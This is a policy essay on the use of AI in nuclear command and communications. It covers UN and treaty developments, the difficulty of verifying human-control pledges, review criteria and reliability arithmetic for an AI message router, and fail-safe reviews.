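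The Western objection has some basis. The resolution describes benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying that a country has given up its weapons, and mentions none for missile warning or communications. Switzerland made a similar criticism but still voted in favour. Its delegate said the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

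The United States probably objected to more than the wording. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour.

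Mexico had softened the draft to win wider support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that it was now much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers still did not support it.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include five of the nine nuclear-armed states, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

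### How much rivals can agree on

A pledge not to let machines decide to fire nuclear weapons may be the most that rival nuclear powers can agree on for now. Few leaders want to give a machine that decision, and they can make the pledge without revealing anything about their networks. Shanahan considers the risk of machines making the decision well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe", yet doubts that governments will reach a formal agreement even on this soon.

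A pledge that covered communications would be much harder to write. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as AI in systems that have used automation since the 1950s, and on where a nuclear network ends when the same satellites also carry conventional traffic. A badly worded pledge could rule out useful programs, such as one that detects when a receiver is failing. Governments might also refuse to list their uses of AI, because the list could show an enemy which parts of the network to attack.

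These difficulties limit joint agreements between rivals more than unilateral promises. Britain, France and the United States have made the broader promise without asking Russia or China for anything in return. The UN resolution takes note of the British and French policy and the 2024 American and Chinese statement, but cites no promise from Russia, whose Perimeter system reportedly has an automatic mode.

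The argument against settling for the narrow pledge is that it prohibits what governments are least likely to do and does not restrict the more likely uses. The 2024 statement does not limit the use of AI for planning, routing and network defence, the jobs American officers have in mind for it. If an AI program failed to deliver the president's order to stop a nuclear exchange, both governments could still say that a person had made every decision to use nuclear weapons.

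Shanahan worries most about AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's forces, and another officer might use the summary to prepare nuclear options. The president's advisers would then rely on the model without knowing it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. They would only have to label their work, but they could easily forget to in a crisis.

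The same difficulty arises in work on conventional weapons. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call "human-in-the-loop" vague, because a program that advises commanders can influence a decision to kill without carrying it out. They propose stricter oversight for systems that depend on machine learning, carry its particular risks, and help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, whether or not a person supervises them.

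In nuclear command, their test would cover a program that assessed missile warnings or drafted the president's options. It would probably miss one that routed launch orders, because that program neither makes the decision to launch nor advises on it. A pledge meant to protect communications should therefore name the jobs it covers, as section 1638 does with authentication. It could state, for example, that no AI program may block a correctly authenticated order or remove a command post from the list of recipients.

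The critics are right about where AI is likely to be used, but that isn't a reason to reject the narrow pledge. The United States and China can keep the 2024 statement as a minimum while each publishes stricter rules for its own network. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

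### Why compliance is hard to verify

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts on both sides could check a neutron reading against an objective standard, but that no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Researchers are studying how AI models reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods used can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

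Inspectors would first have to find the forbidden program. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it can't detect a change to the software inside a command post. A technician could also remove the program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. To rule this out, inspectors would need continuing access to the computers that a nuclear power most wants to hide, and what they learned could help their own country attack those computers.

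Even complete access to the software would not show whether a person was really in control. Suppose a careful officer would reject one AI recommendation in a hundred. An inspector who watched 20 exercises, with one recommendation in each, would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no rejections, the same result as for an officer who approved everything. The inspector could learn more by planting errors in the recommendations. If a careful officer catches half of them, the chance of missing ten in a row is about one in a thousand. But a government would have to let a rival design tests for its nuclear command staff, and officers who knew they were being tested might be more attentive than usual. This would distort the results, because the experiments on overtrust suggest that people become less attentive when a computer is usually right.

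A pledge about the decision to fire is somewhat easier to check than one about a routing program, because a launch system may contain physical parts that only a person can operate, while a routing program has none. In principle, inspectors could confirm that a crew has to turn keys and that no wire bypasses the locks. That would prove a person was present, though not that the person was free to refuse.

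An automatic system deters only an enemy who knows about it, so a state might also have little reason to break the narrow pledge in secret, though the Soviet Union did keep Perimeter secret. Shanahan also warns that the mere belief that a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command system could be destabilising. A government that keeps its promise could therefore still cause instability if its rivals don't believe it.

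Negotiators have few existing inspection arrangements to build on. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. An agreement that named tasks, such as authenticating an order, would last longer than one that named particular kinds of model, which could be out of date before anyone signed it.

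Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not be right for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which governments exchange information to reduce suspicion. Each government could publish a list of jobs it will not give to AI, or describe in general terms how its officers check a computer's advice. A rival couldn't confirm these statements, but could compare them over time with budgets, purchasing records and testimony. Domestic checks can go much deeper. Congress can send auditors with security clearances to examine American command systems, and it could require the Pentagon to report every use of AI in those systems, including uses too sensitive to reveal to another government.

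## How to judge a proposed use of AI in nuclear communications

Even if Congress required the Pentagon to report every use of AI in nuclear command, someone would still have to decide which uses were acceptable. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered 30 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to discuss the subject. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), none of them knew of any process or metrics for assessing a proposed use. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the federation's work on global risks, wrote in a paper for the meeting that debates about AI and nuclear weapons become less "theological" when people discuss particular applications.

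Planners still have some time to set rules. The participants thought much of the American system was too old to run AI soon. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. But *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement in which Admiral Correll called AI "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission.

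### Seven questions, in order

A reviewer should start by asking whether a simpler change would bring the same benefit. The workshop participants wanted agencies to compare each AI proposal with new procedures, reorganisation and simpler equipment. For example, AI might give a president more time by speeding up the assessment of a warning, but so would a decision not to launch silo missiles before the first warheads land.

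If AI still looks worthwhile, seven questions remain:

1. Is the component on the minimum essential links?
2. Can it delay, change, suppress or originate a message?
3. What does it share with other paths?
4. Does it run in hardened equipment when cut off?
5. Is there a fallback that crews practise?
6. How was it tested?
7. Who can remove it?

Reviewers should look first at the minimum essential links because they have no backup. If a program fails on an ordinary satellite link, the order can still reach a submarine by VLF, but if it fails on the last surviving VLF link, the submarine does not receive it. Reviewers should treat any program that these links depend on as part of them.

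What a program can do to a message determines how much harm it can cause.

| What the program does | Harm to "always" | Harm to "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Delays a message | A launch order arrives after the silos are gone | An order to stop arrives after the missiles have left |
| Changes it | Crews reject a genuine order | Crews attack targets the president did not choose |
| Suppresses it | Crews never hear a launch order | Crews never hear an order to stop |
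| Originates one | False traffic delays or discredits a real order | Crews launch without authority, if the codes match |

A program can also change how a reader interprets a message without altering the data. Wolfsthal contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image. Reviewers should therefore treat a program that writes or colours a warning display as able to change a message. A program with read-only access to maintenance records can do none of the four things in the table, so removing a permission is often the easiest way to make a proposal safer.

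The search for shared parts should include the AI program's own supply chain, including its training data, its supplier, the server that sends its updates and the few engineers who understand it. The workshop participants added that staff may start using a program's output for purposes its designers never intended, so a tool for conventional operations can begin to influence nuclear ones without anyone installing it for that purpose.

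To find out whether a program still runs when its command post is cut off, engineers should disconnect the site from everything outside, including the supplier's licence server, and leave it disconnected for days.

Crews also need a way to work without the program. Federation of American Scientists participants feared that people who relied on AI would lose their skills and panic when it failed. A written manual procedure does not protect against that, so crews should regularly complete whole exercises with the AI switched off and without advance notice. Reviewers should compare the crews' times with the deadline they would face in an attack.

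Test results are weak evidence unless engineers tested the proposed version, in the equipment that will run it, with the crews who will use it, and tried hard to make it fail. Even if the results are good, a named officer still needs to be able to switch the program off in a crisis without asking the supplier. The program becomes harder to remove as other programs come to depend on its output, and nuclear certification may slow any change to the equipment. The off switch also needs protection because an intruder could use it, though the intruder gains little if switching the program off merely restores the old way of working.

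Some of these questions should carry more weight than others. A program that can suppress a message on the minimum essential links needs exceptionally strong evidence, even if it does well on the other questions, while one that sorts spare parts can be useful with a mediocre test record.

### A router, worked through

Suppose the war room sends an order over five independent links, each with an even chance of working during an attack. By the redundancy formula, at least one works 96.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose an AI router raises each link's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.6 by steering traffic around damage within the link. The chance that all five fail drops from 0.5⁵, about 3.1 per cent, to 0.4⁵, about 1.0 per cent, so the order gets through 99.0 per cent of the time.

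But all five links now share the router. If f is the chance that it fails during the attack and stops every link, the chance that the order gets through is:

P = (1 − f) × 0.990

This is higher than the original 0.969 only if f is below about 2.1 per cent. A router that fails more often than that makes the network worse, even though it improves every link when it is working.

The result changes completely if a failure only returns the network to its old routes:

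P = (1 − f) × 0.990 + f × 0.969

This is an average of 0.990 and 0.969, so it can't fall below 0.969. Even a router that always failed wouldn't make the network worse.

A real fallback would lie between these two cases, because the switch back to the old routes might also fail. The table shows how often the router could fail before its benefit disappeared.

| Chance that the old routes take over when the router fails | Router failure rate that cancels the gain |
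|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | None |

A fallback that works nine times in ten lets the network tolerate more than eight times as many router failures as a fallback that never works. Engineers with a limited budget may gain more by improving the fallback than by improving the AI.

The network can't return to the old routes if nobody notices the failure, so equipment that the router doesn't control should trigger the switch back. For example, each receiving station could return to the old routes by itself if a scheduled test message failed to arrive.

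Another protection is to have the router manage only some of the links. If it managed three of the five, the order would get through 98.4 per cent of the time while the router worked, slightly less than with all five. But if the router failed and stopped its three links, the other two would deliver the order 75 per cent of the time. The router could then fail up to 6.5 per cent of the time before the network was worse off than with no router, even without a fallback.

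The federation's advice to compare AI with simpler options also applies here. A sixth independent link with an even chance of working would raise the original 96.9 per cent to 98.4 per cent without any AI. A router that controlled all five links and had no fallback would have to fail less than about 0.5 per cent of the time to beat that. The sixth link might cost far more than software, but its failure would not stop the other five.

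### What testing can show

Suppose engineers run the router through n independent trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, statisticians set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

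p ≈ 3 / n

About 140 trials without a failure would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the router fails less than 2.1 per cent of the time. Engineers would need about 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which planners might demand on the minimum essential links. A single failure would raise that to about 47,000. At ten trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. If engineers counted each of the Air Force's twice-yearly simulated launches as one trial, they would need 15,000 years.

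A simulator is much faster, but the trials have to be independent. If engineers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the program always gives the same answer to the same input, they have 300 useful trials instead of 30,000. The upper bound is then 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than it would be with 30,000 independent trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the program will be used, but engineers cannot run trials in a sample of real nuclear wars. Suppose a router fails once in 100,000 ordinary messages but once in ten after nuclear explosions. It would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 ordinary trials without a failure. The engineers would be right about its peacetime reliability but would not know how often it fails after nuclear explosions. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of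 the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. He thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not take a step that might do grave harm until they have good evidence that it is safe.

A supplier who can't prove that an AI program will work in a nuclear war may still be able to show that the network can work without it. Engineers can unplug an AI router, for example, and see whether messages still arrive by the old routes. They don't need to know what the router has learned or predict why it might fail, so the test covers even failures that nobody has imagined, as long as something detects them. The old equipment still has to survive the attack, as it did before anyone added AI.

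### Risk levels, assessments and fail-safe reviews

Hays sorts possible uses into three levels of risk. The high level includes strikes without human authorisation, opaque models that drive launch-on-warning decisions, and spoofing detectors that automatically trigger retaliation. The low level includes predictive maintenance, monitoring of communications links, and training simulators. The middle level includes targeting assistance, programs that prioritise information for leaders, and message routing. Hays warns that a program that reroutes communications could bypass key decision-makers and so shift authority to other people without anyone deciding to.

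This is a useful first sort, but it places some routers at the middle level when they belong higher. Hays defines high risk as the potential for catastrophic or irreversible strategic consequences, and a router that blocked an order to stop a nuclear exchange would fit that definition. His table also describes some uses by how they go wrong, such as a reconfiguration that "inadvertently" excludes someone, which a reviewer can't predict. The same routing program could belong at different levels depending on whether it controls the thin line and what happens when it fails.

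In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025), who researches technology and security at Stanford, offers six criteria instead of levels. A use is less risky if mistakes do little harm, if companies already do something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against a clear correct answer, if the system still works without the AI, and if something can limit the worst consequences of failure. Lin says the criteria can't be measured on a common scale, so policymakers should look at how many a proposal meets.

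Counting how many of Lin's six criteria a proposal meets can mislead. The router would meet four, because companies already use AI in networks, engineers can check whether a message arrived, and a good fallback would make the router separable and limit the damage. It would not meet the other two, low stakes and time for review, and these are the main reasons to worry about it. The criteria work better as a list of weaknesses to fix than as a score.

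A proposal for more formal testing comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo. Several agencies would write a common framework, including Strategic Command, DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. The framework could cover three kinds of test:

- how often a model produces false statements, using realistic and if necessary secret data;
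- how operators behave with the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the system and its operators respond to known kinds of attack on AI.

The test with tired operators is the most valuable addition, because a program that does well in a laboratory may do badly with a crew at the end of a night shift. But the three areas mainly suit programs that advise people. They don't cover a shared fault that stops several links, or a command post that loses contact with everything outside. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply the framework, so the command would help judge tools its own officers want.

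Fail-safe reviews are more independent. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes them as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a country's nuclear weapon systems, meant to find weaknesses and strengthen protection against accidental or unauthorised use. The initiative, an American non-profit, campaigns for every nuclear-armed state to hold them. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 Air Force memorandum about the bomber turn-back procedure that Wohlstetter described.

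The United States is the only country known to have held comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent committee carried out the first between 1990 and 1992 and examined both halves of the always/never requirement. Berghofer credits it with at least one change, the coded control devices that the Navy added to the missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. Congress ordered another review in its 2022 defence act. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had worked with Congress to obtain it, reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results.

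French law sets out a system of government control that separates the chain responsible for security from the chain that would carry out an order, and officials report to Parliament on the system. Britain has a group that appears to look for vulnerabilities across its nuclear deterrent, but the government discloses little about its work.

A government can review its own systems without negotiating with a rival or letting in foreign inspectors, so such reviews avoid the verification problem that has held back agreements on AI. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with four other organisations, urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards through such reviews. Its signatories included a former chief of Pakistan's army and a former commander of India's nuclear forces.

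Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

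The two American reviews were about thirty years apart, which is far too long for software that may change every month. It would be better to hold a full review every few years and a smaller one whenever an agency adds an AI program, gives it new permissions or replaces its model. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly calls for regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations and for independent audits. The federation's framework could supply the tests for each program, and a fail-safe review could look for dangers in how the programs work together.

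The term "fail-safe" can also mislead. A weapon that fails safely usually does nothing, but a communications link that does nothing could keep an order from arriving. A reviewer who considers only accidental use might approve a program that sends nothing whenever its confidence is low. That program would help prevent accidental use ("never") but make a valid order less likely to get through ("always").

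### Three views on where to draw the line

Few specialists want to keep AI out of nuclear communications altogether. The prominent position closest to that is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican in July. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that the declaration calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, which does not rule out more careful uses. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *APLN Members Join Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War* adds that the treaty would cover command, control and launch systems.

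The best argument for excluding AI completely is that if testing can't measure how a program would behave in a nuclear war, nobody can show that its benefits outweigh its risks. The launch order is also short enough to send without AI. A total ban would be harder to weaken than a list of permitted uses, because each new permitted use tends to look like a small step from the last one.

A literal ban on AI in nuclear communications would be almost impossible to apply. Lin points out that people who write reports about nuclear forces almost certainly use word processors that suggest how to finish a sentence, which is already a use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists report predicts that AI will become part of core systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. A ban would also keep defenders from using a tool that attackers can use against them.

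According to Hays, most analysts would limit AI to supporting tasks. Their best argument is that AI offers real benefits in maintenance, monitoring and peacetime planning, where people have time to catch most mistakes. Agencies can also gain experience with AI in these tasks before considering more dangerous uses. Kimball wants firm barriers around the permitted uses, with AI that helps with early warning kept physically disconnected from launch authority and AI-assisted software barred from choosing nuclear targets.

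The weakness of this position is the word "support". The officers whose panel TWZ reported also described their plans as support, and it was on that panel that General Neuman raised the idea of having AI choose the path of a launch order. They promised that a person would always be in the loop, or at least on it. Being on the loop is much weaker because, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, it means only watching the AI decide. Someone watching an AI route a launch order may not be able to stop a bad choice before the message has gone.

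A third group would use AI wherever it does better than people. Lowther and McGiffin come closest to this view with their proposal for an American dead hand, and Neuman uses the same reasoning to argue for AI in a much narrower job, routing. The best argument for this view is that people make mistakes too. If a program delivered genuine orders more often and passed on fewer false ones, insisting on human operators would make nuclear war more likely. That is true, but a better average isn't enough, because copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas officers at several command centres may make different mistakes and correct one another.

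Some of the disagreement is about facts that outsiders can't check, especially how well the current links would survive an attack. The table shows the same calculation for a router that controls all five links and has no fallback.

| Chance that each link works, without and with the router | Order gets through without the router | Order gets through with a working router | Failure rate that cancels the gain | Clean trials needed |
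|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 67.2% | 83.2% | 19% | About 16 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 96.9% | 99.0% | 2.1% | About 140 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 99.97% | 99.999% | 0.03% | About 9,700 |

People who agree completely about an AI router could still reach opposite conclusions about using it, because it would help a fragile network much more than a sturdy one. Someone who thinks the network would barely survive could reasonably accept a router that failed one time in ten, while someone who thinks the network is sturdy should reject one that failed one time in a thousand.

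They may also disagree about how people would behave. Wider use is less dangerous if crews can take over quickly when a program fails. But if crews stop practising or stop questioning the computer, even a supporting task can become a decision that nobody checks. The workshop participants couldn't agree on whether senior leaders would trust AI more or less than their subordinates, and some thought it might correct human biases instead of adding to them. Realistic exercises could settle some of these disagreements, but not how much extra risk of an accidental launch is worth accepting to make retaliation more certain.

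On present evidence, limiting AI to supporting tasks is the most defensible of the three positions, provided that those tasks are defined by what a program can do to a message rather than by its owner's description. No AI program should be able to originate or change a launch order. A program that could delay or suppress an order should stay off the minimum essential links unless crews have repeatedly shown in unannounced tests that the order still arrives in time when the program is switched off.
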